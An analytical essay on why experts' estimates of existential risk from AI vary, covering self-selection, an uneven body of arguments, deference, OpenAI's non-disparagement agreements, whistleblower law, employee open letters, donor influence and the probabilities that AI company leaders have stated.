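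Members of the public who had not chosen to attend an AI event also changed their estimates very little. In the main round of polling for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated the risk before and after reading one argument. Their average rose by about 1.3 percentage points; 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest did not change them. As a control, the researchers included an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The effect of learning about an argument therefore depends on what else the person reads.

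Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not enough to establish that the readings had any effect. Because the 87 people who reached this stage were divided among four texts, Field could have detected only a large difference.

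Given these experiments, a few minutes of reading probably couldn't move a typical AI researcher's estimate from around 5% to that of a typical summit attendee. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of study. Someone who works through the objections, replies and technical results might change their estimate a lot, in either direction, but randomly assigning people to do that would be difficult. A more practical approach would be to record students' estimates before they choose a specialism, then follow both those who go into AI safety and those who don't.

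### Specialists in other fields

Philosophers of religion face a similar suspicion. In one survey of professional philosophers, 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 12% of other philosophers. The specialists might have been persuaded by arguments that their colleagues never studied, or believers might have been more interested in the subject to begin with.

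*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion. Of these, 85 were theists, and only 11 of the theists had previously been atheists or agnostics. When describing why they chose the field, 44% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. Over their lives, 17 people had gone from belief to non-belief or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. Theism therefore seems to be the majority view mainly because of who entered the field, and exposure to the arguments may even have reduced that majority a little. However, people may misremember why they changed their minds, and the sample would have missed those who lost both their faith and their interest in the subject.

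The same questions would be useful in AI safety. If most specialists started out thinking the risk was negligible, self-selection by worried people would be a poor explanation of their current estimates. If most were alarmed before they read any technical work, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the work is convincing.

Astrobiology shows that a field can attract people interested in a question without attracting mainly those who favour one answer. Some scientists had suspected that astrobiologists believe in extraterrestrial life because sceptics never enter the field. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this by surveying 521 astrobiologists and 534 other scientists. Among the astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, compared with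 88.4% of the others. The only sign of selection was among firm sceptics, who made up 0.4% of the astrobiologists and 2.4% of the other scientists.

The result may depend on a broad definition of astrobiologist. Vickers and colleagues included, for example, chemists who study the origin of life on Earth, and few people in their sample had careers that assumed life exists elsewhere. Those chemists can do valuable work even if there is no life beyond Earth. Some AI safety work, such as making today's systems more reliable, is also useful whatever the extinction risk, but a career spent preventing human extinction makes much less sense to someone who thinks that risk is close to zero.

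## Community norms and the arguments that circulate

Few people who think the danger from AI is negligible spend years explaining why. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in 2023 that this distorts the debate as well as the membership of the field. Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time on arguments that AI could be catastrophic, and that no community had put as much effort into looking for counterarguments. A reader who weighed all the existing arguments fairly could still end up more worried than a complete set would justify. Sempere, whose own estimate was around 10%, was mainly objecting to people who said 80%.

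### A tilted set of arguments

Members of Samotsvety compared the debate over AI existential risk to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time defending Christianity than rebutting its defenders, so most objections already have a practised reply, and apologists sincerely feel they are winning the argument. Marxists and libertarians may feel the same way, as do biologists who argue with creationists, and the biologists are right. Feeling that your side is winning is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

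Suppose there are 20 good arguments that the risk is high and 20 equally good arguments that it is low. Each argument for high risk should multiply a reader's odds by 1.5, and each argument for low risk should divide them by 1.5. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all 40 should end at 10%. But if the worried community has found 12 of its arguments, and the sceptics have found only 6 because they think about the subject in their spare time, the same reader will end at 56%. This can happen even when everyone argues honestly, if the reader doesn't account for how much more one side has searched.

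Sceptics' objections also vary from person to person. Sempere had heard people in the AI safety community remark that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting the case, so convincing each one takes a separate conversation. Suppose ten newcomers each raise a different objection, and each objection has a 20% chance of being fatal to the case. A specialist would be right to think, in every conversation, that the objection probably fails. But if the objections are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only 11%. This calculation overstates the problem if there are several separate routes to catastrophe, because an objection might rule out only one of them.

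Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that people may well have put more effort into arguments against the risk than for it. He thought that effort was shallower, aimed at winning casual disputes or filling opinion columns. But he said the debate had gone on for so long that extra effort no longer made much difference. Ten times as much work on one side matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. If the two camps in the example kept going until they had found 19 and 16 of their 20 arguments, the reader would end at 27%, which is still too high but much closer to 10%. Bensinger concluded that selection usually means a reader has to search for a few more minutes, and that it does not justify staying uncertain no matter how strong the arguments look.

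Bensinger also thought the bias might run in the opposite direction, toward understating the risk. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on existential risk, outsiders treat them as the experts, and their field rewards arguments that the technology is safe. MIRI originally aimed to reach advanced AI as quickly as possible, and its founder became alarmed after questioning the assumption that this would go well.

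Sempere answered that MIRI employed Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anybody to say that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a post he had written against maximal pessimism. Another commenter thought one post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had published about the dangers. Bensinger noted that the volume of writing can't by itself count against a view, since people who had discovered a real danger would also write about it a lot.

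The rejoinder about paid staff does expose a gap in Bensinger's reply. A search finds only objections that somebody has written down, while Samotsvety's members were worried about those that nobody has developed because the neuroscientist or engineer who might have done so lost interest after an afternoon. Those objections might not have been good. One that the forecasters mentioned, that AI progress is more plodding than extraordinary, looks much weaker after the advances of the past three years.

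More of the case against AI existential risk is now in writing. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives selected counterarguments alongside the arguments, and *Against Doom and Pause AI* collects sceptical essays. However, the first comes from a group that studies AI risk and the second is one person's selection, so the case against probably still has less organised effort behind it. Whether readers see arguments and counterarguments together matters, because in AI Impacts' polling, listing counterarguments beneath each argument reversed the argument's usual effect.

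Sempere's argument is a good reason to discount the impression that one side has an answer to everything. It doesn't show how far to lower an estimate, because that depends on how strong the missing arguments would have been.

### Deference

Many people base their estimates partly on what others think. In a recorded conversation in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that his independent impression of the risk is over 50%, but that he doesn't give that number because other people think the risk is lower. He tends to give 10–20%, which takes their views into account, as in remarks TechSpot quoted about the chance of AI taking over. He does this even though he told Zhao (2025) that he timed his retirement from Google so that he could speak freely.

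Hinton could truthfully publish either his independent impression or an estimate that also takes other people's views into account. If his independent impression were 55% and the people he listens to averaged 5%, a published estimate of 15% would give his own judgement only a fifth of the weight.

Deferring to other experts is often sensible, since anyone can be persuaded by a bad argument, but it can mislead readers who treat the published figures as independent judgements. Suppose one expert's independent impression is 60% and another's is 4%. If the first defers halfway to the second and publishes 32%, while the second publishes 4%, a reader who averages the published figures will get 18%, whereas the average of the independent impressions is 32%. The second expert's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight because it is also half of the first expert's published figure.

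A staff member at the careers charity 80,000 Hours described a similar process in reply to Sempere. They found the arguments of highly worried experts fairly persuasive and adopted a lower but still substantial probability, then reduced their estimates because of concerns about selection, which is partly why they ended up near 5%. They noted that such discounting gives the worried experts a reason to state more extreme numbers, so that readers who discount them will reach the right estimate. Another commenter suspected that 5% often just means "can't rule it out", since hardly anyone says 0.1%.

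Deference, shared reading and shared friends also make people likely to be wrong in the same direction. If *n* estimates each have a variance of σ², and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Fifty opinions with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about three independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 3.3. With a correlation of 0.1, the fifty would be worth between eight and nine. Four people with independent errors would be more informative than fifty who all learned about AI risk from the same two books.

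Nobody knows the value of ρ for p(doom), because the errors can't be observed. Agreement doesn't prove that ρ is high, since people with good independent evidence would also agree. The formula applies equally to low estimates, so a thousand researchers who dismissed the risk after hearing the same joke about killer robots would provide little more evidence than the first few.

### Which numbers are respectable

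Isaac King and other critics of the term "p(doom)" have suggested that people sometimes state one to show that they belong to a group. The number that earns approval depends on the group. Bensinger guessed in 2023 that the comfortable answer among effective altruists was a medium-sized number, high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's. Some groups of friends would think a person foolish for saying less than 90%, and others would think it foolish to consider the subject worth discussing at all. In academia and machine learning, even 10% might sound crazy, and saying nothing was easiest.

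Sempere found it suspicious that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. He thought leading figures there probably treated the arguments for high risk as the rational ones, which would reward newcomers for being persuaded. Taking people away from their normal lives can also make them more receptive to unusual ideas, true or not. A cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran residential workshops, alleged after leaving that one usually hidden aim had been to make participants scared of AI "in a very particular way". Bensinger had attended two of the workshops and thought neither was dishonest.

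Bensinger accepted that the community exerted some social pressure, but thought that people outside it faced more pressure in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everybody sounds like science fiction, and Bensinger had found it hard to weigh properly without colleagues who were willing to discuss it. On this account, people who move to the Bay Area come under the community's pressure but also escape the pressure outside it. Either change would make them more worried, so it would be more informative to track their estimates after they leave.

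### A survey of safety researchers

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people replied, and none gave DeepMind as their employer.

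Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. Bensinger then asked about the same loss resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%, and answers varied widely by respondents' employer.

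| Stated employer | Respondents | Mean, second question | Median, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 17 | 45% | 35% |

Leaving out the five respondents from MIRI would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, so they alone don't explain the high result. The wording may explain some of it. One respondent who answered 50% to the second question said it could also cover futures in which AI never becomes advanced enough to give people what they want, and that their answer on a narrower reading would be more like 15%.

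Before releasing the results, Bensinger invited people to forecast them. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one forecaster expected a median of 6% on the first question, less than a third of the actual figure. The forecaster's own answer was 4%, partly because they also gave weight to people outside the field. Bensinger's own earlier prediction was too high. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a very similar claim. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations who could be identified in the survey, 11 (58%) did.

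The results were also higher than most estimates already in print. One participant in the discussion, who kept a database of such estimates, ranked them about fourth highest out of 15. The difference might arise because people with high estimates are reluctant to put their names to them. Bensinger suggested that someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists might also keep quiet for fear of starting a panic. Another participant recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon, and realized only afterwards that they had given those people lower numbers than usual.

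However, three other anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. In one, 75 people gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though the question included misuse, which should have raised their answers. Only 1 of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's. That survey also offered a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Knowing that Bensinger was very worried may have influenced some of his respondents. Attribution may well lower published estimates, but we can't separate its effect in these comparisons from differences in who answered and what they read on the form.

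### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People who want to fit in with colleagues have to judge what those colleagues think, and they often get it wrong. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

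Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The share was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. These figures are not estimates of p(doom), partly because a nuclear war could leave much of humanity alive. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, also pointed out that "plausible" might mean at least 1% to one person and merely possible to another. However, some respondents found the comparison too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Some were worried about catastrophe but still optimistic about the field, since 23% agreed with the statement and also expected NLP research to have a good overall effect on the world.

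Respondents predicted their colleagues' views well on some questions. They expected a roughly even split on whether artificial general intelligence (often described as AI that matches people across most intellectual work) should be a significant priority for the field, and 58% agreed that it should. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in NLP, predicting 47% on average when only 17% agreed. They also underestimated by more than 15 percentage points how many colleagues thought the field was good for the world. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion.

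Uncertainty could produce some of the same errors, because people who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%, which overestimates small minorities and underestimates large majorities. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, at 21 points. The sample leaned towards Twitter users (37% of respondents had heard about the survey there), so respondents may have shared a distorted view of the field.

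Misjudging colleagues' views can change which arguments people hear. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers to dislike it. If many researchers do this, each will see little work on the topic and conclude that few others care. Outsiders can also misjudge researchers' views. One reader of the organiser's summary had expected fewer NLP researchers than it reported to take general intelligence seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic.

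In Field's 2025 survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues found no such simple division. The strongest pattern in its data, mostly about the value of scale, explained only 12% of the variation. Opinion may have become more polarised between the two surveys, but a questionnaire about AI safety is also more likely to reveal a division over safety than one that covers a whole field.

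AI safety researchers misjudge one another as well. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These researchers generally did not think that making AI safer and making it more capable were mutually exclusive, but they expected their colleagues to think so. They also overestimated how highly their community valued intelligence compared with skills such as collaboration. Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' opinions on such familiar matters could easily misjudge their opinions on p(doom) too, although neither finding concerns the probability of catastrophe.

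## Jobs, funding and the cost of speaking out

An engineer at an AI company who publicly puts existential risk from AI at 30% is calling their employer's product dangerous. A professor who gives the same estimate may look foolish to colleagues, while a researcher at a nonprofit that exists to reduce the risk may give its donors a reason to keep funding it. An estimate of 0.1% would also affect each of them differently.

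### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value. Equity vests over several years, meaning employees gradually earn the right to keep it. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learned at work. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets.

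In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to their silence. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave them to sign. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Piper wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Vox later obtained hundreds of related documents. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, senior executives, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed some of them. Some employees had only a week to decide, and most signed.

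Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The company then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. NBC Los Angeles reports one exception, for people whose agreements had both sides promise not to criticise each other.

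Nobody disputes that the terms existed, but how many people they kept from saying something alarming is a matter of inference. Altman's reply doesn't settle it, since a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Because the terms were secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee who raised no worries had none or had agreed not to mention them.

The agreement allowed anyone to state a probability. A former employee could have said 40% and refused to discuss OpenAI, but would naturally have been asked why the estimate was so high. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have explained that estimate freely, because the agreement did not restrict praise. The agreement therefore mainly discouraged high estimates.

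Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and forecast AI progress there, put the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. When he quit in April 2024, he refused to sign away his freedom to criticise the company. He said that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the NZ Herald reports. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, it was 85% of his family's net worth, and he was still under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's later assurances suggest that he may not have lost the money, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Someone who risks that much for that freedom is probably sincere, though that doesn't make his 70% estimate correct.

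A penalty like this one does not always lower the average published estimate, because people who are more worried may be willing to give up more money to speak. Suppose four people leave a company believing that the risk is 5%, 15%, 30% and 70%, for an average of 30%. The first has no criticism to withhold and the last refuses to sign, but the middle two take the money and keep quiet. The two public estimates average 37.5%, and the leavers look more divided than they are.

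OpenAI's decision to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements provides a rough test of whether those agreements had held back many high estimates. If they had, many such estimates should have appeared soon afterwards, but most of the people released made no immediate public comment. They may have had nothing alarming to say, but many still had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because their confidentiality agreements still applied and shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation.

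### Speaking after leaving

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 after ten years there, is the usual example of an expert who could speak freely only after leaving. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Hinton quit to work full-time on raising awareness of the danger. Hinton gave a milder account on Twitter at the time, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He also told reporters that, at 75, he was getting too old for technical work, which fits his later remark to Zhao about the timing of his retirement.

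He held back out of consideration for Google, his employer, and nothing in this account suggests that the company threatened him. A ban on retaliation would not remove his reason for holding back.

It's harder to say how much leaving changed the estimates Hinton gave. Shortly before he left, he had come to believe that AI might surpass people much sooner than he had thought, so his public statements would probably have become more alarming even if he had stayed. To isolate the effect of the job, a researcher would need a private estimate from before he left and a public one from soon after.

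Former employees may also have incentives that affect their risk estimates. Alexander lists several people who left AI companies and kept warning about the technology, including Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Jacob Coxon. They are good evidence against the theory that companies invent the danger to sell their products, since they gave up company jobs and, in some cases, risked a great deal of money. But Kokotajlo and Christiano both went on to start nonprofits concerned with AI risk. Although people in that position have lost a reason to keep quiet, they now have an incentive to keep their risk estimates high.

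### Letters from employees

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks up to and including human extinction, without giving a probability, and wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed.

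Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told reporters that the current OpenAI employees had stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The numbers are tiny, but a list of named employees who were worried about AI that summer would have missed four of the five current employees who signed.

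California adopted some of these ideas in September 2025 in a law called SB 53. The whistleblower section, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, forbids the developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response. If employees can show that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

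The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out several gaps in the law. The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which a court could interpret as a large part of the workforce or a single team. It excludes contractors, who often test models for safety. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

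This section of SB 53 does not protect employees who speak to journalists or the public, which is the more important limit for published estimates. Someone who tells a newspaper that they put the risk of extinction at 30% gets no protection from it. Telling the attorney general might not be protected either, because the report must concern a "specific and substantial danger", and a general forecast about the century is not specific. SB 53 could make officials much better informed without changing the published estimates.

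Two years after the Right to Warn letter, employees found a less risky way to speak. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

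A first-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 (76%) gave their names. By 2 August there were 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026). It is harder for a company to get rid of hundreds of employees who agree with its own chief scientist than to quietly get rid of one critic. Zvi quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's workforce had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google.

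Some of the signers who were still anonymous probably had reasons other than fear of their employer, such as avoiding attention online. In akrolsmir's copy, roughly a third of the Google signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and a sixth at OpenAI. Yet few people at Anthropic can have expected punishment for agreeing with their chief executive.

Speaking out is safer when others have already done so, which can make opinion appear to change suddenly. Suppose ten colleagues share the same worry. The first will sign a letter alone, the second will sign once one person has, the third once two people have, and so on. All ten end up signing. But if the second person waits for two signatures instead of one, nobody follows the first and the letter has one signature. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of cascade in 1978. Because two almost identical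 groups can produce one signature or ten, the jump from 13 signers in 2024 to more than 1,100 in 2026 is poor evidence of how much beliefs had changed.

The organisers also attracted signers by keeping the wording mild. Zvi thinks they said about as much as they could without losing support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that they had played down the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%.

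A person with almost any p(doom) could therefore have signed the text. In the public comments, one signatory, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that good outcomes were most likely, while another, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

For most employees, giving a high estimate is probably still riskier than giving a low one, but this varies by company. Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic have both given substantial estimates in public, so a researcher there who says 10% is not dissenting, and might have less to justify than a colleague who says 0.1%.

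### Academics

Academics have no equity in their university, and tenured professors are hard to dismiss, but they all depend on the good opinion of colleagues, who review their papers and grant applications and decide whom to hire. This seems to have discouraged talk of extinction before 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they hoped to change this. They made the statement easy to sign, since someone who put the risk at 1% could agree with it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

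Michael and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that some language researchers were worried before such statements became common. But their questionnaire was confidential, and it does not show how many of those researchers had kept the worry to themselves or why.

In an August 2023 essay, Yoshua Bengio explained his earlier silence by writing that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI, and that for years the field's results had seemed far from human abilities. Concern for his reputation played little part in this account. If many professors were like Bengio, they said little about extinction because they were not thinking about it, and an anonymous survey would also have found low estimates. Some of the academics behind the rise in concern after 2023 had changed their minds, rather than finally admitting what they had long believed.

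Once Bengio and Hinton had spoken out, a junior researcher who raised the subject could at least point to two of the most distinguished people in the field. But open scepticism remained respectable. When Grace and colleagues published their survey in January 2024, several researchers criticised it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and called the emphasis on extinction "baseless speculation" that drew attention away from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. A colleague who publicly put the risk at 30% could have expected the same criticism.

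The stigma therefore appears to have weakened since 2023 without reversing. Judging by Field's 2025 survey, academics who dismiss the whole subject may now be unusual. Professors may find it easiest to give a small number that is clearly above zero, which would pull some estimates up and others down. The balance will also differ between departments. A doctoral student may find it awkward to say 0.1% in an AI safety group, or 20% in a group that works on the harms AI already causes.

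This evidence comes mostly from famous professors and people willing to talk to a magazine. Academics with the most to lose, such as those waiting for a permanent job, are the least likely to have described how speaking out could harm them.

### Donors

People at AI safety nonprofits have more reason to avoid a low estimate. If an organisation's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, they will find it hard to explain why anyone should pay them to prevent one. If they put it at 99%, donors may see little point in paying for work that seems almost certain to fail. An estimate between these extremes makes it easier to justify funding.

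Critics worry that a few donors have too much influence over estimates of AI existential risk. Many of the largest donors are connected with the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued that one unrepresentative school of thought dominated the field, and called for more diversity and democratic control. In a post accompanying the paper, they said they lost friends and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether doing so would turn funders against them and their institutions.

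Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied how effective altruists promote concern about AI, told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda for AI. The magazine was similarly suspicious of the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose group had funding from effective altruist donors. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought.

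The donors' gifts and their worries about AI are documented, as is Cremer and Kemp's account of their colleagues' fears. But fear of losing a grant does not show that a donor withdrew one, and neither the fear nor a withdrawal would show that anybody changed a probability to please a donor. A documented case of a funder dropping a grantee over a low estimate would make the charge much stronger, but Weiss-Blatt's remarks to the magazine do not include one.

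Donors could still bias the published estimates without corrupting anyone. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants. Half put the risk at 5% and half at 25%, so their average is 15%. A donor who finds the worried applicants' proposals more convincing funds 30 of them and 10 of the others. The average among the funded researchers is 20%, although all of them are honest and none has changed their mind. Telling grantees that they may speak freely would not change that average.

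Some donors have offered prizes for arguments against their own views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates, including its 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if advanced AI arrived. Arguments for a much lower or much higher number could win the same amount. FTX collapsed two months later, but Open Philanthropy, another large funder, ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and several of the winning essays argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many people in the field believed.

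These contests are hard to reconcile with the idea that donors only want to hear alarming numbers. However, a prize is a single payment, and the worried donors chose the judges. A sceptic who wins one still has to find a salary for the following year, while a researcher who shares the donors' view can keep applying for grants.

Defenders also reply that nobody would enter AI safety for the money, because many of its staff could earn far more at an AI company. Kokotajlo, who had previously worked at an AI safety organisation, accumulated about $1.7 million in equity in roughly two years at OpenAI. People with technical skills are therefore unlikely to enter the field out of greed. The argument is less convincing for staff with experience in campaigning or AI policy, who might struggle to find similar work elsewhere. It also doesn't cover what people say after they join, when their friendships,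 reputation and sense of purpose may depend on the danger being real.

Accusations about motives can be made against either side. Safety researchers may exaggerate the risk because their jobs depend on it being high, and engineers at AI companies may play it down because their equity depends on it being low. Both accusations need evidence that the incentive changed people's estimates.

The little evidence available does not support critics who say that funded researchers exaggerate the risk in public. If they did, their anonymous estimates should be lower than their published ones. The anonymous estimates in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey were mostly higher than published ones, though the comparison is rough.

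Concern also extends well beyond the people these donors pay. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Alexander concludes that independent experts are just as worried as those at AI companies, but the survey cannot show this because it had no representative sample of company staff to compare them with. Still, most of these researchers do not work for AI safety nonprofits, so donor funding does not explain well why so many experts take the risk seriously. It could more plausibly explain part of the gap between the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% and the safety leaders' estimate of 25%.

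## What company leaders gain and lose by naming a number

The head of an AI company can state a p(doom) without worrying what a manager will think, but investors, customers, recruits, regulators and judges may respond to it. Many critics believe leaders exaggerate the danger because doing so is good for business. Leaders also have reasons to play down the danger, and several of the most prominent have never given a figure.

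### The figures

In September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he really hated the term. He then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". That 25% may cover much more than extinction. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between and suggests he was speaking loosely.

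Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Amodei had earlier given a range of 10–25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in a 38-page essay in January 2026, he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. That warning describes the risk if people fail to intervene in this way, whereas his 25% presumably allows for the chance that they will.

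Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has put the risk at 10–20%. After releasing a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, have said only that their estimates are above zero.

Yann LeCun put the chance of AI doom below 0.01% in April 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs. In September 2026 Axios reported that he considers any estimate a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This claim is much weaker than his earlier one, since someone who saw a 5% chance of nuclear holocaust could agree with it and still put doom at 1%.

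| Leader | Date | Figure | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Various | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | None | The underlying risk is "pretty high", but people would rally to prevent catastrophe |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Above zero | Big enough to take seriously |
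| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | Worth researching very carefully |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |

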